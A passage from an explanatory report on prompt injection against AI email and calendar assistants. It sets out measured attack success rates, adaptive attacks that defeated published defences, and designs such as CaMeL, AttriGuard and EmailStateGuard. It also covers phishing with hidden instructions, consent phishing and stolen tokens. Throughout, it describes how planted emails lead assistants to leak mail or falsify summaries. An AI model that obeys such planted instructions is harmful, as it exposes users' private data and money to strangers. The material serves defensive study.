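In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the plain command worked 4.58% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of twenty such emails succeeds is about 61% (1 − 0.9542^20), assuming the attempts are independent.

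| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 4.58% (plain command by email) | 21% | 61% | 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | 36% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. A rate of 4.58% could mean that every assistant follows the command in about one email in 22, or that one assistant in 22 follows it every time and the others never do. In the second case, sending twenty emails to one person is no better than sending one. The actual pattern is somewhere between the two. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the plain command worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 once in 80 trials and on DeepSeek-V3.2 eight times in 80. Put into the formula separately, those rates give a 22% chance over twenty emails for the first model and 88% for the second, a difference that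 the average doesn't show.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes attacks by an automated tool from Gray Swan. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, which quotes the card, the attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, as the formula assumes, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The attacks succeeded quickly against some targets but failed against others even after a hundred attempts. These tests took place in November 2025 and involved coding agents, so they are a better guide to the effect of repetition than to the current risk from email.

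Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on answering questions about a document, summarising it and continuing a piece of code. The model followed 15.9% of the instructions to make an error closely related to the task. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would have succeeded in about 41% of cases, but the researchers observed 33.0%.

Attempts also depend on one another because attackers learn. In the competition, successes against several models came faster once participants had apparently found a working strategy and reused it. An attacker who emails a stranger hears nothing when the attack fails, but he can connect his own mailbox to the same assistant and practise there until an email works. The victim might then receive only one email, and its chance of success would depend on how well the attack transferred to her account.

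However, a mail provider may block a sender after the first few messages, and the woman may become suspicious when the fifth strange parcel notice arrives. An email also counts as an attempt only if the assistant reads it.

### Why the rates disagree

A fixed list of attacks tests a model against what attackers have already tried. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) instead trained a model to write attacks for the AgentDojo benchmark and rewarded it when they succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained model's attacks succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the best standard template. Against GPT-5-nano, a small model, the rates were 11.49% and 1.6%.

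*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter for malicious text in front of it. Every attack on a fixed list failed, but attacks that the researchers' system revised in response to failures succeeded 8.2% of the time. The figures in this section for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from fixed attacks, so a determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates.

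The success rate also depends on how much the user's request leaves the assistant to decide. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks on this basis and found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the request left the most open, but in 13.9% when it was fully specified. A planted bill looks like part of the task when the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever bills have arrived, but is harder to pass off when the user asks it to pay a named person a stated sum.

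Most tests also assume that the assistant reads the malicious text. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, examined systems that search a large collection and give the model only the few most relevant items. In 11 standard collections, ordinary malicious text never appeared among the results for natural questions. When the researchers added a short string of words designed to match a particular question, the text reached the top results almost every time, for as little as $0.21 per question.

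When the woman asks what is on this week, ChatGPT looks for recent messages, so the attacker doesn't need to adapt the parcel email for it to be found. If she asks what the school wrote about the trip, a search by topic might never return that email. The attacker could adapt it to that question only if he guessed what she would ask. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the assistants were typically asked to read the latest email, which favours the attacker.

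An email also has to get past the spam filter, which a simulated inbox leaves out. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of their emails through four popular public classifiers for spam and phishing, and each flagged between 6 and 11 of them. Gmail and Outlook use their own filters, but the attacks on live accounts show that enough of the emails got past those too.

Finally, many tests measure a model without the product around it. Gong and colleagues reached the commercial models through developer interfaces, added no safeguards beyond a standard set of instructions, and turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it low. ChatGPT and Gemini add classifiers, restrictions on web addresses and confirmation prompts, which should lower the rate of successful attacks. But the software around the model can also have flaws that help attackers, such as ChatGPT treating every bing.com link as safe, and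 a test of the model alone would not reveal them.

The developer's standing instructions can change the result. In *Render Before Reading*, a 2026 paper on another defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack under the default instructions. The records showed that it had often put off payments because the request was too vague. For the main experiments, the researchers told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. The original result of zero successful attacks partly reflected general caution about payments, which is useful in an assistant but different from recognising an attack.

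None of these tests gives a success rate for ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude as people use them, connected to a personal mailbox with all the product's safeguards in place. The companies could measure this on test accounts. Chu, whose survey runs to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that extend over several conversations, so there is no comparable figure for how often an attacker can plant a false memory that still works a month later.

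## How well defences have worked

A company that runs an assistant can defend against emails containing hidden instructions at several points. It can train the model to ignore the instructions, or filter out the email before the model reads it. If the model follows the instructions anyway, other software can remove links that would send private data out, or ask the user before sending anything. The company can also design the assistant so that an email cannot start a new action, even if the model follows the hidden instructions. Researchers report their best results for defences that control actions, but the defences known to run in consumer products are mostly training, filters, link checks and confirmation prompts.

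### Gemini's layers

In a June 2025 post, Google described its "layered" protection for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app (Google, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), the approach is meant to make attacks harder, more expensive and more complex, which is a more modest goal than preventing them.

Some of the layers act on the model or on what it reads. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways to find weaknesses, and Google also trains the model to ignore planted instructions. Classifiers filter malicious instructions out of the content Gemini reads, and "security thought reinforcement" adds reminders that steer it back to the user's task. SC Media lists other layers that act later, which remove unsafe formatting and suspicious links, prompt users for confirmation, and show them security notices.

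In a later post, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". According to a summary on daily.dev, Google uses a tool called Simula to turn newly discovered attacks into artificial examples, and retrains its classifiers on them. Simula increased the amount of this data by 75%, according to the same summary, but that figure doesn't measure how well Gemini resists attacks.

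Google could improve the classifier to block SafeBreach's notification attack once it had an example, but users were exposed until then.

Adding layers also helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because an email that resembles a routine office notice is more likely to fool every layer. Suppose a classifier misses one malicious email in ten, and the model would follow the instructions in one in ten if it read them all. If the two failures were unrelated, one email in a hundred would succeed (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the model instead follows half of the emails that the classifier misses, five in a hundred succeed.

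### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain forbidden content.

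In the automated attacks, a program wrote malicious texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. More than 500 people also competed to write attacks by hand.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded far more often.

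| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for malicious text | Above 90% |
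| PIGuard | A separate model looks for malicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Human attackers beat every defence they attacked. Together they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search.

Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google offers Model Armor to businesses through its cloud service, so the result does not show how often the classifiers in the consumer Gemini app fail.

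The attackers also had advantages that a stranger with an email address lacks. They had ample computing power, and the program that attacked the detectors received each detector's confidence score for whether a text was malicious. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not what resources that would take. A stranger who practises on his own Gemini account learns only whether his email worked, so he improves it more slowly.

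Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary workplace rules, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block more genuine email. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

Attackers may not need to adapt their methods to get past existing defences. Wu and colleagues tested their false mailbox notices, which succeeded 73.54% of the time without a defence, against several of them. The rate was 72.92% with Spotlighting, 71.25% with Prompt Sandwiching, and about 70% and 71% with two detectors that used language models. Reminding the model of the user's request changes little because a false notice does not look like a rival command.

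Defences written specifically for email did only slightly better. When Wu and colleagues told the models not to take risky actions based on unverified claims about the mailbox, 60.63% of attacks still worked. When they used a detector that only put a warning in front of emails making such claims, 69.58% still worked. A detector that withheld those emails might have stopped more attacks, at the risk of hiding real delivery failures.

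### Link checks and confirmation prompts

If the model has already followed the planted instruction, ordinary software can still keep the data from leaving. A link check removes images and links with suspicious addresses before the answer appears. The user loses little, perhaps a picture from a newsletter. But the check has to distinguish safe addresses from unsafe ones, and HackedGPT and ZombieAgent both got around ChatGPT's checks. Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini needed no web address.

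Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider confirmation prompts a modest inconvenience in an email and calendar assistant, because someone who has asked for an email to be sent will usually be willing to check it. The user can quickly read the recipient's name and the message on a desktop computer, but would have to listen to it all with a voice assistant.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can hide private data in characters that do not appear on the screen. Even a careful user could therefore approve a harmless-looking reply to a stranger without seeing the private data in it. Software that tracked where each part of the message came from might expose the hidden data.

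SafeBreach could hide one question behind another because Gemini asked for the user's approval within the conversation. A separate window in which ordinary software displays the actual action would be harder for an attacker to manipulate.

In controlled trials by Wu and colleagues, requests for confirmation or further authorisation stopped only 12 of 480 attacks (2.5%). They attribute these 12 to how the assistants were set up rather than to the models recognising the attack. They argue that requiring approval for every risky action would stop more attacks but disrupt the automation people want from an assistant. The protection also depends on whether people read the requests and which actions the product treats as risky. In ShadowLeak, for example, ChatGPT did not ask before opening a web page.

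### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode switches features off instead of judging each request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations on 13 February, and an update on 4 June extended it to personal accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans among those covered. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, restricts personal use to "eligible" accounts, whose owners can turn the mode on in their security settings.

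With the mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so its requests do not reach an attacker's server. Deep Research and Agent Mode stop working. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers, and it cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

The rule for connected accounts is less clear. In June, Help Net Security reported that personal accounts could still use connectors whose data OpenAI had already synced, but that the mode blocked live connector access and all write actions. The current help page says the mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but doesn't list which actions conflict. The woman could probably still ask about her week if OpenAI held a synced copy of her mail and calendar, but without one ChatGPT might be unable to check them.

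Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research. It would also have stopped the versions of ZombieAgent that opened pages on the attacker's server. Miyamura's calendar attack relied on developer mode, which users cannot combine with Lockdown Mode. Limits on web requests would not have prevented the theft through the shared clipboard, which took place inside OpenAI's systems, but blocking live access to Gmail probably would have.

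The mode does not stop planted instructions from reaching the model. A stranger's email or file could still make ChatGPT give a false answer, for example about an overdue electricity bill. Memory works as before, so the mode does not remove a false entry that an attacker has already planted. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient, but they may do so exactly when they want ChatGPT to work in their mailbox.

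Willison (2026) approves of the mode because its limits follow fixed rules and do not rely on another AI model that an attacker could fool. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined data thief.

OpenAI says that most users do not need the mode. It wrote that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" in the version of its help page that The Decoder quoted, but calls it "a known security risk" in the current version. OpenAI's advice and Willison's inference may both be right, because the advice is about how likely an ordinary user is to face an attack, while the inference is about what would happen if a capable attacker tried.

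Fixed rules also fail if the software does not enforce them properly. On 6 November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point Research had found a way around Lockdown Mode through a flaw in the surrounding application, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. OpenAI says the mode cannot guarantee that no data will escape. Neither its announcement nor its help page gives a measured success rate.

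### Designs for an email and calendar assistant

Lockdown Mode applies the same limits to everything a user asks. A more flexible design works out what each request needs and allows only that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, which they call patterns, and apply several of them to an assistant that handles email and a calendar. They consider three kinds of request:

- summarise the current status of a project
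- tell my regular collaborators that I will be on holiday next week
- reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting

The fixed plan described earlier works for the project summary, which only requires searching the mailbox and writing an answer. The holiday message needs a more flexible plan, because the assistant does not know at the start how many people it will write to. It can commit to finding the regular collaborators and sending each of them the same message. A malicious email cannot then add a search for bank statements, but it might still affect who receives the message, since the assistant identifies collaborators from the mailbox. The assistant might mistake an attacker who had sent enough emails and invitations for a collaborator, and tell them when the user would be away.

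Another option, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees the contents of an email. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools, so it cannot act on an instruction planted in one. Its output goes into a labelled container, which the privileged model can pass along without opening. Ordinary software inserts the text when it carries out the action.

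The quarantined model can still produce harmful text. If its task is to draft a reply, a planted instruction can change the draft, and the privileged model will not detect the change because it never processes the draft.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, takes this separation further by having the model write a computer program for each request. In an example adapted from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the woman asks her assistant to email this week's appointments to her sister, and types in her sister's address. Her calendar includes a stranger's invitation that contains an instruction to find and forward her bank statement.

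1. A model that sees only her request writes a short program. It reads the week's calendar, has another model turn the entries into a list, and emails the list to the sister's address.
2. Ordinary software runs the first line and stores the entries, including the stranger's instruction. The model that wrote the program does not see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the entries and writes the list. The instruction may fool this model, but the model can only produce text.
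4. The software sends that text to the address already in the program.

The stranger doesn't get the bank statement, because no line of the program opens the mailbox. He cannot redirect the email either. As with any fixed plan, he can still corrupt the content, here by making the second model add a false appointment to the list.

In tests by He and colleagues, no fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the assistant's usefulness fell by about 20%, and it processed about five times as much text as an undefended one. They say usefulness fell because CaMeL plans without seeing what is in the mailbox or on the web page, so it does poorly on tasks that depend on that content.

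Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a much smaller loss for email assistants, because what a stranger has written should rarely affect which actions the assistant takes or their order. This assumes that the assistant can produce a flexible enough plan. Both groups had a stake in the answer, since Debenedetti also co-wrote the paper on design patterns, and He and colleagues were presenting a rival to CaMeL. The measured loss deserves more weight than the expectation, but it comes from benchmarks that cover many kinds of work besides email.

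### A reply with what the sender asks for

Suppose a woman gets an email from the secretary at her son's school asking for the date of his last tetanus vaccination. She tells her assistant to reply with the information the sender asked for. The assistant cannot know what to look for until it reads the email.

A program written in advance can handle this by leaving a placeholder for the question. It reads the email, has the quarantined model extract the question, searches the mailbox for the answer and replies to the sender. This works for the school, but it would also send the latest bank statement to a stranger who asked for it. The stranger would not need to hide anything in his email, because the user has told the assistant to give the sender what he wants.

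To prevent this, the software needs a stricter rule, such as one that forbids an outsider's text from determining which private information goes to that outsider. This rule blocks the school's request as well as the stranger's, because in both cases the sender's question determines the search and the result goes back to the sender. The requests differ only in whether the woman wants the sender to have the information, which the software can't determine from the path the data takes.

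The assistant could find the vaccination date and ask the user whether to send it to the school. A question about one fact and one recipient is easier to judge than a general request to use Gmail. But she would have to answer each time, and the assistant could not reply to such emails while she slept.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow this kind of request in their design and accept the remaining risk that a planted instruction will add hidden private details to the reply.

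### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard (He et al.) is designed to keep the flexibility that CaMeL gives up. The assistant reads emails and plans freely, but before it uses a tool, AttriGuard checks whether the user's request or the outside content caused the action. To do this, it reruns the step with a version of the content that keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as a command.

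In the parcel example, the assistant reads the stranger's email and proposes to search for the bank statement. In the second run, the email still mentions a parcel but no longer reads as an instruction. If the assistant no longer proposes the search, AttriGuard treats the email as the cause and blocks the search. It would allow a calendar search, because the woman's question about her week calls for one.

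A model can respond differently to the same input, so a simple repeat could raise false alarms. AttriGuard gives the second run the same earlier steps as the first, tries several degrees of weakening, and compares the meaning of the proposed actions, not their exact wording.

Like AttriGuard, MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, runs the model twice. MELON's second run removes the user's request and keeps the outside text, whereas AttriGuard's keeps the request and weakens the text. An attacker who knew how MELON worked could write an instruction that took effect only in the first run.

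He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on two benchmarks. No fixed attack succeeded, usefulness fell by about 3%, and the assistant processed about twice as much text. They then adapted the attack method of Nasr and colleagues and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. On Gemini 2.5, 6.6% of these attacks succeeded. Other defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through 29.5% to 82.0%.

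This partly counters the pessimistic findings of *The Attacker Moves Second*, since AttriGuard held up fairly well against a strong automated attack. However, He and colleagues tested their own system, and people had beaten defences that the automated search could not. Skilled human attackers might therefore exceed the 6.6% success rate. AttriGuard also offers no proof of security, because outside text still reaches the model that makes the plan.

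Some requests let outside content determine part of an action. He et al. give the example of a user who asks the assistant to email Alice if a web page is in English, and Bob if it isn't. The page's language may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but AttriGuard should still block an email to Carol. He et al. don't claim this protection when the user lets the content fully determine an action. That exception appears to include a stranger who openly asks for a bank statement after the user has told the assistant to send whatever the sender requests.

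### Checking the claim against the mailbox

Wu and colleagues built a narrower defence against their own attack. It relies on the mail provider, which knows whether an email's claim about the state of the mailbox is true. Their prototype, EmailStateGuard, makes two checks before it allows a related action:

1. It asks the mail provider, through the user's authenticated connection, whether the claim is correct. If an email says that the mailbox is full, for example, the software looks up the storage used. It blocks the action if the records contradict the email.
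2. If the claim is true, the software checks whether the proposed action, its recipient and its extent fit the user's request and make sense as a response. A full mailbox is no reason to send private messages to an unknown address.

None of the 480 attacks succeeded with EmailStateGuard in place. Two defences that check the assistant's actions without verifying the claim did worse. Attacks succeeded 26.67% of the time against Progent, which restricts tools according to the user's task, and 37.50% of the time against AlignmentCheck, which looks for signs that the assistant has strayed from its goal. Both still did much better than the defences that only mark or scan the text.

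A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Wu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 0.79%, but they note that it ignores the repeated use of the same emails. The original 480 trials used 120 different emails, each on four assistants. If the defended trials did the same, and each email counts as one test, the upper limit is

1.96² / (120 + 1.96²) ≈ 3.1%

It is less clear how well EmailStateGuard would work against other attacks. It can look up whether a mailbox is full, but no mail server can confirm that a school needs a form by Friday or that a parcel is waiting. Only the second check could help against such claims, and Progent's result suggests that limits based on the user's task let some attacks through. The results also cover only attack success, so they do not show how often the software would block an action the user wanted.

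### What runs in consumer products

Google says its protection against malicious content covers both the Gemini apps and Workspace, and OpenAI documents Lockdown Mode for personal accounts. Other defences are visible in the products or in the attacks that bypassed them.

| Defence | Known use in consumer assistants |
|---|---|
| Training against planted instructions | Gemini, and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser |
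| Classifiers for malicious text | Gemini |
| Checks on links and web addresses | Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot |
| Confirmation prompts | Gemini, ChatGPT |
| Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT, if the user turns it on |
| CaMeL and AttriGuard | None known |
| EmailStateGuard | None known; research prototype |

Companies do not disclose all their defences, so some may already use parts of the research designs. According to the daily.dev summary, Google applies fixed rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another, which would resemble a limited version of a fixed plan. The evidence on the mailbox check is more direct. Wu and colleagues report that existing email applications do not verify claims about a mailbox's storage, although they could look it up through the same connection they use to read the mail.

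## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Criminals have put instructions for AI assistants into web pages and emails, but the companies that found these instructions have seldom shown that an assistant followed them. The evidence on stolen tokens is stronger. Investigators have traced two thefts from the break-in to the stolen data, though the thieves did not need to manipulate a model, and most of the known damage was to firms.

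### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages a month, mostly from static English-language sites such as blogs and forums. The archive skips pages behind a login, so it contains little social media.

A plain search for phrases such as "if you are an AI" mostly returned articles about prompt injection, because such articles quote the attacks. Google therefore collected pages that contained well-known phrases, had Gemini judge each phrase's purpose and whether it looked out of place, and had people check the results.

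Much of the rest was not criminal. Some site owners hid jokes that told an AI reader to change its tone, and others asked AI tools to add context when summarizing their pages. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. A few owners wanted to keep AI programs away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a small number of instructions for an assistant to steal data, and several to delete the files on its user's computer. The one data theft Google describes was a site owner's experiment, and Google considered the deletion command unlikely to work. Researchers had published more advanced methods of theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

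Google repeated the search on several monthly copies and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google gives only the percentage, not the number of cases. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300, and both are increases of 32%. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each copy. A copy of three billion pages would contain 50% more malicious cases than one of two billion, even if they were no more common per page.

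The method also finds crude attacks more easily than sophisticated ones. A search for familiar phrases will catch an open command to an AI, but it would probably miss false mailbox notices like those that worked well for Wu and colleagues. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording. The low sophistication it reports therefore partly reflects what it searched for, although the search should have caught the published attacks if criminals had copied them in large numbers.

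The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that such text is already on the web. It describes growing tension between automated AI readers and the sites they use, which fits Google's account of site owners trying to influence or repel those readers.

None of this shows how common these attacks are in email. Google searched the web because it is easy to observe, and outside researchers can't search private mailboxes. A web page affects the woman in the earlier example only if her assistant opens it, but a stranger's email arrives in her mailbox whether she wants it or not.

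### Emails written for a person and an assistant

Barracuda, an email filtering company that can see into many mailboxes, claimed in July 2025 that its analysts had found malicious instructions hidden in harmless-looking emails. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) gives no number of emails and names no victim. Its main example is a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot that someone else had reported and Microsoft had already fixed, and most of the rest concerns what attackers "could" do. The post, which ends by advertising Barracuda's email protection, is weak evidence that anyone was attacking assistants at the time.

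Barracuda's findings of 7 October 2026 are more specific. The company found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), a summary for the security company Malwarebytes, describes two examples.

In one attack, an email gave the reader a locked attachment and its password, but also contained hidden instructions meant to influence how an assistant summarised or handled the email. Arntz explains that such text could make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent, so a user who had ignored it might go back and open the attachment.

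In the other case, a hidden block contained an instruction for the assistant to falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority in its summary. An employee who followed that advice could send the firm's next payment to the attacker. At home, the equivalent would be a summary telling the woman to pay her electricity bill into a new account.

The second email doesn't require the assistant to send anything or open a web page, so no confirmation prompt would appear. In tests by Gong and colleagues, models also followed planted instructions more often when these were close to the user's request, and adding one more item to a to-do list is very close to a request for a summary. The attack is therefore plausible, but this is an inference from other tests.

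For such an email to cause harm, it has to get past the mail filter, and the assistant's software has to pass the hidden text to the model. The model then has to follow it, and the user has to act on the result. Barracuda's findings establish that someone sent such emails. Arntz points out that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. If the tool passes on only the visible text, the model never receives the rest. Neither Arntz nor Mascellino gives the number of emails or reports an assistant that complied.

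### Hidden text that is meant for a filter

Some phishing emails contain hidden text meant to mislead spam filters rather than to instruct an AI assistant. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) covers more than a million such emails, which posed as messages from retailers. Counting these as attacks on assistants would make that threat look far larger than anyone has shown it to be.

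Some phishers target the AI filters that screen incoming email rather than AI assistants. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that Sublime Security, another email security company, found phishing emails padded with long passages in tiny print. One contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would read this dull text and judge the email harmless. Luke Wescott, who works on detection at Sublime, had seen a few dozen unique cases in the week he spoke to IT Brew, but said, "We did not see it work."

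Microsoft built a search for emails with invisible characters, which can carry instructions that an AI system reads and a person doesn't see. According to Microsoft (2026), the search led it to phishers who were instead using the characters to disguise words that a mail filter would otherwise detect. Software that looks for these characters will therefore find both kinds of email, and someone still has to read the hidden text to learn whether the sender was targeting an AI system or a mail filter.

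Barracuda has a commercial reason to stress the threat to assistants. In June 2026 it launched a new email security product, and its chief executive described email as a place where "humans and AI interact, making it a much bigger target", according to Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026). Sublime also sells email security, which makes Wescott's admission more credible, since a success would have been better for business. Barracuda's commercial interest doesn't make its examples false, but it is a reason to ask for counts and outcomes before using them to estimate how often people face such attacks.

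### How a stolen sign-in opens a mailbox

An attacker who can get into a user's account does not have to plant instructions for the assistant. When a user signs in to ChatGPT, the website gives the browser a session cookie that keeps the user signed in. Anyone who copies a valid cookie into another browser may be able to use the account without the password or second sign-in factor.

Criminals can steal a cookie with a fake sign-in page. DQ Channels' *Sneaky 2FA phishing kit evolves new tricks to bypass security checks* describes a campaign, analysed by Barracuda, that targeted organisations in finance, insurance and services. Victims received emails claiming that messages had been held back, with a button that led to an imitation of Microsoft's sign-in page. The fake page passed everything the victim entered to the real Microsoft, including the response to the second-factor check. When Microsoft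 accepted the sign-in and issued a cookie, the fake page kept a copy.

The known targets were firms, but the method could also work against consumer accounts because they use session cookies too. Barracuda recommends passkeys or physical security keys, which work only with the genuine site's address, so a fake page can't pass the sign-in along.

They do not protect a cookie that is already on the user's computer. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords and cookies from a browser and send them to the attacker, who can use the resulting log or sell it. If the woman's computer has picked up an infostealer, a theft through ChatGPT could go like this:

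1. The malware copies her ChatGPT cookie.
2. The thief loads the cookie into his own browser. If the session is still valid, ChatGPT opens as her account, with her old conversations and saved memories.
3. He asks ChatGPT to find any emails about her mortgage.
4. OpenAI's software attaches the Gmail token it already holds, and Google returns the emails.

To Google, the request looks like the woman's own because it comes from the same application with the same token. Nobody has signed in to Google from a new device, so a warning about new sign-ins would not help her. The confirmation prompts don't help either, because they appear on the thief's screen and he approves them. He could also turn off Lockdown Mode for a chat, just as she can.

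The same malware would probably have copied the victim's Google cookie too, which would let the thief open Gmail directly. In that case, ChatGPT mainly saves the thief time, since he can ask for what he wants instead of searching years of mail. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a staged attack in which an intruder used Copilot this way.

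The stolen ChatGPT session matters more when the woman tries to shut the thief out. Suppose she ends all her Google sessions and changes her Google password, which also cuts off ChatGPT's access to her mail. A week later, ChatGPT can't answer her question about the school trip, so she reconnects Gmail. If the thief's ChatGPT session is still open, reconnecting gives him access to her mail again. DQ Channels advises security teams to revoke sessions, reset passwords, and check for changes to second-factor methods, forwarding rules and connected apps. People who use an assistant should do the same for its account.

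An assistant login in a log of stolen credentials shows that malware reached a computer where someone had used that assistant. The login may no longer work, the thief may never have tried it, or the owner may never have connected a mailbox. A count of these logins therefore measures how many accounts are exposed, which could be much higher than the number thieves have used to read someone's mail.

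### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, the attacker persuades the user to authorize an application that the attacker controls. The attacker then gets a valid token without learning the password.

1. The attacker registers an application with Google under a plausible name, such as an AI calendar helper, and has it request access to mail.
2. He sends the woman a link to Google's real consent screen, which names the application and lists what it wants.
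3. She signs in, completes her second-factor check and agrees.
4. Google issues tokens to the attacker's server, as it would to any application she had approved.
5. The server reads her mail through the same interface that ChatGPT uses, until she removes the application or changes her Google password.

A passkey stops the fake Microsoft page but not this attack, because she is signing in to the real Google. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help either, since the address is genuine. She has to decide whether to trust the application, and the consent screen gives her little information to help her decide.

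An AI tool is a good disguise for a malicious application because users expect it to need access to their accounts. A user might wonder why a torch app needed to read all her email, but an assistant that promises to organise her week has an obvious reason to request access. ChatGPT itself requests permission to read and send mail, and requires users to approve every permission it requests. A malicious application could request almost the same permissions.

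Google's review of developers is an obstacle to attackers, but they could avoid its strictest form by asking only for permission to send mail. That permission would still let them write to a victim's friends in the victim's name.

In the two large token thefts of 2025 and 2026, users had connected genuine products, and the thieves stole the tokens from the companies that held them. Those cases show what a thief can do with a valid token, but not how often people grant one to a fake assistant.

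### The Drift tokens

A company that connects its product to other services holds a token for each customer who agrees to the connection. An attacker who breaks into that company can take many customers' tokens at once, even if the customers did nothing wrong.

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales and marketing. Firms connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and in some cases to email. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice to clients from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen tokens for Drift's connections to other services.

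*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the account of investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant. From at least 8 to 18 August, the attacker used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from firms' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud service keys that could give access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

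At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number of Google Workspace accounts". The attacker could reach only accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not other mailboxes in the same organisation. Google revoked the tokens and switched off the connection 19 days after the attacker read the mail.

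The theft of Drift's tokens is the closest documented parallel to a theft of ChatGPT's Gmail tokens. The attacker read people's email through access they had given to an AI product, without their passwords and without sending them anything. He also did not need to manipulate Drift's model, so the same theft would have worked against any product that held such tokens, whether or not it used AI.

The direct victims were organisations. According to McDermott, some gave a different account of the attacker's aims and believed he wanted customer contacts and support records for later attacks. Those records may describe ordinary consumers. Anyone harmed this way would have had their data taken from a company's database, whether or not they had ever used an assistant.

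### Context.ai and Vercel

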